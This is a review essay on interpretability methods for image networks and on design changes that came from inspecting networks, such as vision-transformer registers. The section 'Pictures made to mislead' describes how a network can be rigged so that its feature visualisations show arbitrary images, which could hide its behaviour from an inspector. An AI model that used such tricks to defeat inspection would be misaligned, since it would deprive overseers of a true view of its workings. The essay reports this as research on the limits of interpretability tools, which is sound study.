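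A unit in the next layer gives each filter a weight, and in a random network about half of these weights are negative. The three methods then differ as follows:

1. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights and the inactive filters. It adds up a random half of the active filters, and if there are many, their sum still looks like the patch. For another unit it adds up a different half, with the same result.
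2. The gradient also drops the inactive filters but keeps the negative weights. It subtracts active filters about as often as it adds them, so the copy disappears in noise.
3. The deconvnet drops the negative weights but keeps the inactive filters. It adds up filters of every kind, which cancel as in the last column.

By this argument the deconvnet should produce noise too, and in a small network without pooling it did. With max pooling, however, the deconvnet sends each value back to the position of the largest response, where the filter was usually active, so it behaves almost like guided backpropagation. In the remaining cases the filter was inactive, and the resulting errors may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

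Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and so did the deconvnet once they added a pooling layer. In a 16-layer VGG network with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

Trained filters respond to some patches and not to others. If they respond mainly to edges, the picture recovers the outlines of the photograph but not the smooth regions. Training therefore affects what the picture leaves out, but the class that the user asks about has little effect. Nie and colleagues drew two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and compared the two resulting pictures. The gradient's pictures differed far more than those of the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to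 a person, but the trained VGG network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient picture changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

The proof covers random networks, and its extension to trained ones relies on the observation that in VGG, the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions. The proof also concerns pictures of class outputs, whereas a single filter in an early layer combines far fewer inputs, so its own weights are less likely to average out.

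### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the same concern into a test that anyone can run on any method. If a picture shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They took Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting from the output layer. After each step they made the picture again and measured how similar it was to the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothes.

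| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Coarse map of where the last convolutional layer supports a class | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without negative values | Hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the two methods above | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Signs changed, outline remained |
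| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed as the image fades in, multiplied by the pixel values | Signs changed, outline remained |

The last two methods keep the outline because they multiply by the photograph. The product is zero wherever the background is black, whatever the network has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its guided backpropagation picture of a handwritten digit changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the pictures with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, and found them strikingly alike. Someone who sees the outline of a bird will tend to conclude that the network looked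 at the bird, even though an edge detector would produce a similar outline.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, but Nie and colleagues in effect ran the same test on it when they applied it to a VGG network with random weights. The deconvnet failed because it reproduced the photograph.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the general pattern. Of the eight methods it compares, all those that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

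In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. In a photograph of one bird, an edge detector finds the bird's outline, which a good classifier should also use, so similar pictures before and after the scrambling are hard to interpret. The paper instead used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer and produced different pictures for a random network, so it passed the test, as did the gradient.

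This doesn't necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues. A network that doesn't need the digits for its task may learn filters that ignore them, and partial recovery of the image would then leave the digits out. The picture would correctly show what the whole network ignores, but would still reveal little about any one unit.

Researchers have continued to use the original test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats the finding that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer intended to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT's saliency maps changed substantially when the weights were random, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test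 can only expose bad methods. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

### Predicting what excites a unit

After 2013, many researchers returned to activation maximisation. Its pictures start from random pixels rather than a photograph, so the objections about recovering the input don't apply. Early results looked like noise, and later versions added rules to make the images look more natural. The best-known version, published by Chris Olah and others in 2017, produces striking images of eyes, fur and wheels.

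*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people understand a network. In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that very strongly activated a chosen feature map in GoogLeNet. The other activated it very weakly. For help, the screen showed reference images for the same feature map, either synthetic ones made by Olah's method or other photographs from ImageNet. Without reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

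| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, repeated | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest | 23 | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images contain information, but ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, contain more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than beginners. Feature maps hand-picked for being easy to interpret gave about the same results as random ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

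Borowski and colleagues argued that a task about photographs is the right one, even if it might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage, because people want to know how a network treats natural images. They did not test deconvnet pictures, but their study suggests that readers of Zeiler and Fergus's gallery may have learned a good deal from the photograph patches alone. The projection might have helped with the feature map that seemed to respond to grass.

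In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task online with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. They wanted to know whether bigger and more accurate networks were also easier to interpret. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

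None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine networks. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, although those two classify images much more accurately. Evidently, designers could improve architectures without making the individual units clearer, and the units did not become clearer as a side effect.

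The comparison is less certain for synthetic images. Researchers had developed the method for making them on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its main settings for each network, but it may still have suited GoogLeNet best. They also left the transformers out of this part because there was no accepted way to make such images for them.

Zimmermann and colleagues got their most damaging result by making the task slightly harder. In the standard version, the two photographs are the ones in ImageNet that excite the unit most and least. The harder version replaced them with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic images.

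Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate peak of very strong responses and found that responses tapered off smoothly instead. A separate peak would have suggested that a unit responds to one thing at its very strongest and to something else below that, in which case the references would be about the wrong thing. Its absence makes it more likely that people had only a rough idea of what the unit does, which was enough for extreme cases. The researchers ran this version of the experiment on only two networks, both ResNet-50s, but it bears directly on Zeiler and Fergus's gallery, which shows only the most extreme responses.

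A defender can also argue that single units are the wrong thing to picture. If a network represents "dog" by a pattern across many units, each unit will look confusing even though the network as a whole is understandable. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one feature per unit, but point out that people did better than chance, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong. If the defence is right, understanding a network requires tracing how units work together, which is the aim of circuit analysis.

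### Pictures made to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that classify photographs normally but whose feature visualisations show whatever the builder wants.

Their first method uses the fact that activation maximisation never shows the network a photograph. It starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and a small classifier can tell both from photographs (theirs was right 99.49% of the time). Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers, D is one that responds to doughnuts, and E is the classifier, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for anything else. The builder adds three units:

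B = max(0, D − 100 × E)

C = max(0, F − 100 × (1 − E))

A = B + C

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic doughnut | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation on A produces a picture of a doughnut, because only unit D can affect A when the image is synthetic. If an extra filter replaces D, the picture can be anything, and Geirhos and colleagues chose the *Mona Lisa*. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, its top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

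The second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so a network's builder can add a component that stays inactive until the response exceeds the strongest one to any photograph, then takes over. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make the pictures of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

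Someone might sabotage a network to hide its behaviour from an inspector, though few designers would do this to their own. The first trick would not fool a deconvnet, which starts from a real photograph, but Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which others also manipulated the choice of natural example images.

The tricks raised the question of whether ordinary networks also process synthetic images and photographs along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues compared how units in an untampered GoogLeNet responded to photographs of a class and to the synthetic image for the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic image scored close to 0, so the response to a synthetic cat was about as similar to the response to cat photographs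 as the response to a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The researchers concluded that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. They accepted that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but expected the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, to process both in the same way. Their conclusion is a fair challenge for the class outputs they tested, although a synthetic cat with strange colours and textures could still correctly show that a unit responds to ears.

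Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any maximising image can guarantee. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of a grey image like this:

```
brightness    0     3     6     9

unit 1        0    0.1   0.2    1
unit 2        0    0.8   0.9    1
```

Two functions that both respond most to white and least to black have identical feature visualisations, even if they respond differently to everything in between. Without further knowledge of the function, the safest prediction of its response to a new image is halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which one could predict without looking at the visualisations. This has been shown to hold for neural networks in general, and even for some much simpler classes of function.

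The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that most pictures mislead. Borowski's participants did well above chance using pictures that had no guarantee of being reliable, probably because trained units behave more regularly than the worst case and because people know what photographs look like. Olah and his co-authors had themselves written in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and later recommended combining it with real examples. Geirhos and colleagues agree that feature visualisation is useful for exploring a network, but advise against using it to confirm a claim.

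### The 2013 diagnosis reconsidered

Almost none of the criticism undermines what Zeiler and Fergus saw in AlexNet's first-layer filters, because a picture of such a filter shows the weights themselves. The picture would pass the randomisation test automatically, because random weights look like noise. Zimmermann and colleagues left the first convolutional layers out of their study because people can inspect those filters directly. But even an accurate picture of a filter doesn't show whether the network would do better with a different filter.

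The evidence for false patterns in the second layer is less secure, because Zeiler and Fergus saw them through the deconvnet. But some of the objections to the deconvnet are weaker for this layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared units in the fifth layer and the output layer, and found that the pictures depended less on the choice of unit in the output layer. In the second layer, a unit's own weights directly determine which first-layer filters enter the picture, so the choice of unit probably matters more.

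The deconvnet could have produced some of the false patterns itself. At a stride of 4, it places copies of the 11-pixel filters 4 pixels apart. If it filled every position, three copies would cover most columns of pixels but only two would cover every fourth column, which could leave a faint grid even with perfectly smooth filters. Pooling leaves many positions empty, so the pattern would be less regular. At a stride of 2, any such grid would be finer and harder to see. The redesigned network's cleaner pictures are therefore weak evidence that its features had improved, since the change of stride would have altered the pictures anyway.

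A designer could test whether the patterns in the second-layer pictures come from what the filters learned by giving AlexNet random first-layer weights and making the pictures again, which requires no training. If the patterns remained, the procedure or the stride would be causing them. To find out whether they harm the network, the designer would still have to change only the stride and compare the errors. Zhang's experiments with blurring are better evidence of aliasing in AlexNet than the pictures are.

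The second-layer pictures gave good reason to suspect the stride, but they couldn't show that it caused the problem. That may be enough for someone looking for ideas, but when each training run takes days, it matters how often the pictures point to a change that works. Borowski and colleagues warn that their task doesn't measure how helpful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks. The task also doesn't test whether the images help designers predict which changes will lower the error.

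## Designs that came from looking inside networks, 2016 to 2026

The best evidence for Zeiler and Fergus's claim would be a network that someone improved because of what they saw inside it. Their own redesign of AlexNet is a weak example because they changed several parts at once. Later researchers produced clearer examples, mostly by examining the sizes of weights and responses rather than pictures of features.

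### A tool for experts

In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Liu, Shi and colleagues at Tsinghua University repeated the complaint of 2013 almost word for word. They wrote that building good networks takes "a substantial amount of trial-and-error" because nobody clearly understands when and why they work. They built a program called CNNVis to help experts understand, diagnose and refine a network. Six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, helped design it over a year.

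CNNVis draws the network as a diagram. It calculates each unit's average response to every class and groups units with similar averages. It shows the patches of photographs that excite each unit most, and draws the strongest connections between groups. The user can also colour the connections by how fast their weights are changing.

One expert used CNNVis to compare versions of a network trained on CIFAR-10:

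| Version | Convolutional layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 11.33% |
| Shallower | 7 | 11.94% |
| Deeper | 20 | 14.77% |
| Four times as wide | 10 | 12.33% |
| Twice as wide | 10 | 11.47% |
| Half as wide | 10 | 12.61% |
| A quarter as wide | 10 | 17.39% |

In the deeper network, he found several layers in a row with almost no negative weights. Their inputs came from ReLUs and were never negative, so their weighted sums were nearly all positive and the next ReLU left them unchanged. Several layers without a working ReLU between them can compute no more than a single layer can, so he concluded that some were redundant. In the widest network, several units in the lower layers detected almost the same thing. In the shallow and narrow networks, more of the groups near the top mixed up cars and trucks.

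These observations fit the error rates, but the expert was explaining results he could already see in the table. He said CNNVis would help him find layers to narrow or remove. Liu and colleagues don't report a network in which he did so, and no version beat the original. Redundancy also doesn't explain why the deeper network got worse, because extra layers could in principle leave the error unchanged, as Kaiming He and colleagues had argued a year earlier.

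The second case is more convincing. Another expert had changed the network's output function and loss, and training had stalled far from a good result. He had given up after a long time printing out numbers from the program. In CNNVis he saw that the weights in most layers had almost stopped changing and that the great majority were negative. Many units output zero for every class, and their share grew towards the top of the network.

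He could then work out the cause. If a layer's inputs are positive and its weights negative, the sums are negative and the ReLU turns them all into zeros. The ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs, so training can't adjust the weights through it, and the unit stays at zero. He added batch normalisation before each ReLU. Normalisation subtracts the mean, so some of a unit's sums become positive and pass through the ReLU, even if all of them were negative before.

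The repaired network trained properly and had an error of 9.43%. The diagnosis was real, though by 2016 many designers would have tried batch normalisation without one. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the original network with batch normalisation, so the improvement over 11.33% may have come from batch normalisation alone. They also didn't compare these experts with others working on the same problem without the tool. They left the third case, in which an expert refined a network that already worked, to a video that accompanies the paper.

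The expert found the fault in the stalled network by checking the signs of the weights and which units were inactive. The pictures of features helped him little, because the network had learned hardly any.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Hadji and Wildes (*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, 2018) divided the complaint about these networks into two questions: what the filters have learned, and why some architectures are better than others. Zeiler and Fergus had hoped that answering the first would help answer the second.

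The most thorough answer to the first question covers ten units in GoogLeNet that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the network one unit at a time and traced the weights between units. They called a set of connected units a circuit.

Each curve detector takes most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects it to each one. When the earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. The later unit therefore responds, in effect, to short pieces with the right orientation at each point along that curve. Pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

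A smaller version, with weights made up for the example, detects an arch from three kinds of line:

```
              rising /         level -          falling \

top row       0   0  -1       -1   1  -1       -1   0   0
bottom row    1   0   0        0  -1   0        0   0   1
```

An arch has a rising line at the bottom left, a level one at the top and a falling one at the bottom right, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An upside-down arch gives −3 and a level line across the top gives −1, and the ReLU turns both into zero. A straight line rising from the bottom left to the top middle gives only 1. The real detectors also respond weakly to straight edges at a matching angle.

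Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves. For example, when they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the next unit's grew. They also looked beyond the strongest responses, which matters because Zimmermann and colleagues later found that people could predict little besides those. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. The strongest responses came reliably from curves, but such responses are rare, and many images that excited the unit weakly had no curve he could see. When responses were weighted by size, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Cammarata and his co-authors attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves he had missed, which is plausible but leaves a lot to explain. A barely visible change to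 a drawn curve can also shift a unit's response by several standard deviations.

The hardest test was to build the circuit without training it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that set about 50,000 weights across five layers, based on their account of how the curve detectors work. The resulting circuit responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as GoogLeNet does, though it handled colour and texture less well. A picture of a curve would not have given them enough information to set these weights. Their account meets the standard for mechanistic understanding better than anything else known about the middle layers of such a network.

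But it doesn't answer Hadji and Wildes's second question. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, so the detectors can't explain why some of these networks are more accurate than others. Ten units are also a tiny part of GoogLeNet, and other units are harder to trace. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, a researcher has to untangle 25 possible connections from a single set of weights.

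### Why AlexNet's two halves specialised

The same group explained an oddity that did concern the architecture. AlexNet's first-layer filters had split between its two processors, with colour filters on one and shape filters on the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that the same split appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two separate branches, and that it also appears when the training images show places instead of objects.

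Voss and colleagues suggested that the division reinforces itself. If the first layer of a branch happens to have a few more colour filters, the second layer learns to use colour, which makes additional colour filters in the first layer more useful.

There are stronger examples in GoogLeNet, where most layers have four branches. In one layer, all 30 curve-related features are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. If each feature had landed in a branch at random, the chance of this would be 0.2³⁰, or about one in 10²¹. Filter size can't be the whole reason, even if larger filters suit curves better, because the 5×5 branch in the previous layer specialises in colour and has no curve features.

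Voss and colleagues then asked whether the split creates the division or only makes it visible. In an undivided version of GoogLeNet's first two layers, they looked for the main patterns in how strongly units connect to one another. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They reasoned that a network with more than two branches should also divide by fineness. They trained one with four, and it had one branch each for fine black-and-white patterns, medium patterns mostly in black and white, medium patterns in colour, and coarse colour.

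So they predicted, at least roughly, what a change to the architecture would do inside the network, but they did not predict whether it would lower the error or report whether it did. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) notes that designers of mixture-of-experts networks, where a separate function decides which branches handle an input, use special techniques to make the branches specialise. AlexNet's branches specialised without such techniques.

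Designers reused AlexNet's split of filters into separate groups, but for efficiency. *Deep Roots* (2017) puts the saving at about 57% of the connection weights, although calculating from the filter dimensions gives only 38% for the convolutional layers. Layers with many such groups had been in use for years before Voss and colleagues explained how the split affects the features. Neither their work nor the work on curves produced a more accurate architecture.

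### Odd patches in vision transformers

The clearest case of inspection leading to a new design comes from vision transformers. These networks turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token, and in every layer each token takes in information from the others through attention. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. An attention map shows how much the class token takes from each patch.

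In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, did badly with LOST, a program that finds objects using a network's internal maps. DINOv2 was good at other tasks, such as estimating depth, and LOST had worked well with DINOv2's predecessor, DINO. When Darcet and colleagues compared the two networks' attention maps, they found that DINO's followed the objects, while DINOv2's had bright spots scattered over plain backgrounds.

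The tokens at these spots were about ten times as large as the others, measured by the square root of the sum of a token's squared numbers. Only about 2% of tokens were affected. These large tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six versions of the network. Their patches looked very much like the neighbouring ones, so the network could discard them without losing much of the picture.

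To find out what the odd tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens:

| What the classifier had to work out | Ordinary token | Odd token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Pixels of the patch | Error of 18.4 | Error of 25.2 |
| Type of aircraft in the photograph | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Type of car in the photograph | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

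For example, a token from a patch of empty sky held little information about that patch but a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, 69.0% compared with 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to find redundant patches and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. This destroys the information about the patch itself, which matters for any task that depends on identifying what is at each location.

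If that is right, giving the network somewhere else to store the information should make the odd tokens disappear. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens that belong to no patch, which they called registers, and discarded them at the output. Other researchers had tried much the same thing in 2020 to improve machine translation. Darcet and colleagues then trained three kinds of vision transformer with and without registers. The first figure in each cell is without them:

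| | ImageNet accuracy | Labelling every pixel (ADE20k) | Finding objects with LOST (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, trained on labels | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captions | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The very large tokens disappeared from all three networks. This is a much better test than Zeiler and Fergus's redesign, because each pair of networks differs in one respect and the change removed the fault it was meant to fix. DINOv2 and DeiT-III also became far better at finding objects, but OpenCLIP became slightly worse, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Darcet and colleagues couldn't fully determine which aspects of training produce these tokens.

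The diagnosis did not determine how many registers to add, so "Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared DINOv2 models trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. Performance on tasks that depend on individual patches was best with a moderate number, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. The final design used four.

### The neurons responsible

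Adding registers requires retraining the network, which takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by finding out how the large tokens arise. They tracked the size of the tokens through OpenCLIP and found that it jumped in layer 6, after the step that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten units in that step had consistently high responses at the affected patches.

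To find such units automatically, they took every unit in the layers before the jump, averaged its response at the affected patches over many images, and kept the ten with the highest averages. To test whether these "register neurons" caused the large tokens, they set each neuron's response at a chosen patch to its highest value across all patches, and its response at every other patch to zero. The large token moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange several in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

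Jiang and colleagues then moved the large values out of the image tokens entirely, by adding one empty token to a trained network and sending the register neurons' responses there. Without further training, DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for the version trained with registers. Scores for finding objects rose by as much as 20 points.

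Jiang and colleagues also found a use for the large values that Darcet and colleagues had not considered. Some networks trained on captions misclassify an object if someone sticks a label with another word on it. Since a token with large values loses the information about its own patch, the researchers moved these values onto the label, which made the network 43% more robust to this trick.

The experiments raise some doubt about the storage explanation for registers. When Jiang and colleagues switched the register neurons off instead of redirecting them, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so the network does depend on the large values. But they report that these values can also take the form of a bias in the attention step. If the bias is the same for every photograph, as other researchers have found for similar values, it can't store information about any particular photograph.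 Storage would then be only part of the reason the network depends on the large values. Registers would still be useful, but their explanation would be in doubt, as it is for batch normalisation.

Researchers also need to agree on what counts as an odd token. Darcet and colleagues chose their cut-off for DINOv2 by eye, after seeing that token sizes fell into two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures by taking each network's largest 2% of tokens. This is fairer, but it means every network has odd tokens by definition, so researchers still have to show that these tokens differ from the rest in more than size.

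### Layers designed to pass a small test

Designers of language models have also diagnosed networks by looking for simple tasks that they can't do. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and others wanted to know why state space models did worse than transformers on text. Like linear attention, a state space model keeps a running summary of the text.

They tested attention and state space models on artificial recall tasks. In one, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", then sees "c" and has to answer "4". Attention solved the tasks, but the existing state space models did poorly. A related task came from research on the internals of transformers, which had found components that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that it will follow again.

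Fu, Dao and their colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at recalling particular words and at comparing words across a text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. One part shifts the sequence by a step, so that if "4" follows "c", the two line up. The layer multiplies their signals and stores the result, and a second multiplication retrieves it when "c" appears again. H3 roughly matched attention on their recall tasks. On ordinary text, an H3 model with 125 million weights came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in predicting the next word.

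The remaining gap suggests that the recall tasks had not captured everything attention does. When the designers kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, the model beat the transformer by 1.0 points. In 2025 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu also used artificial tasks to compare architectures, because differences between modest-sized models trained on ordinary text are often mostly noise. His comparisons led him to add layers that mix each word with its neighbours.

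### What the designers looked at

In all three successful repairs, the designers began with a specific failure and measured something closely related to it. When training stalled, they measured the signs of the weights. When LOST could not find objects, they measured the size of the tokens, and when a model could not recall a letter's number, they checked its answers to a small test. None of them needed to know what a typical unit responds to.

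A picture of what excites a register neuron would presumably show dull background, which might have misled a viewer into calling the neuron a background detector. Jiang and colleagues point out that most research on single neurons has tried to match them to features of the input or output and has neglected other functions they might have. They found this function by changing the neuron's responses and observing the effects.

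Designers still used trial and error after diagnosing a problem, but much less of it. Darcet and colleagues had only one number left to choose and needed six training runs to compare the options. H3's designers still had to find out how much attention to keep. The expert who used CNNVis tried a single known remedy.

Most of the gains are small when measured by ImageNet accuracy, which the field had used since 2012. Registers added half a point to DINOv2's accuracy and nothing to DeiT-III's, although they made DeiT-III more than twice as good at finding objects. An automated search that ranked versions of DeiT-III by ImageNet accuracy would not have favored those with registers.
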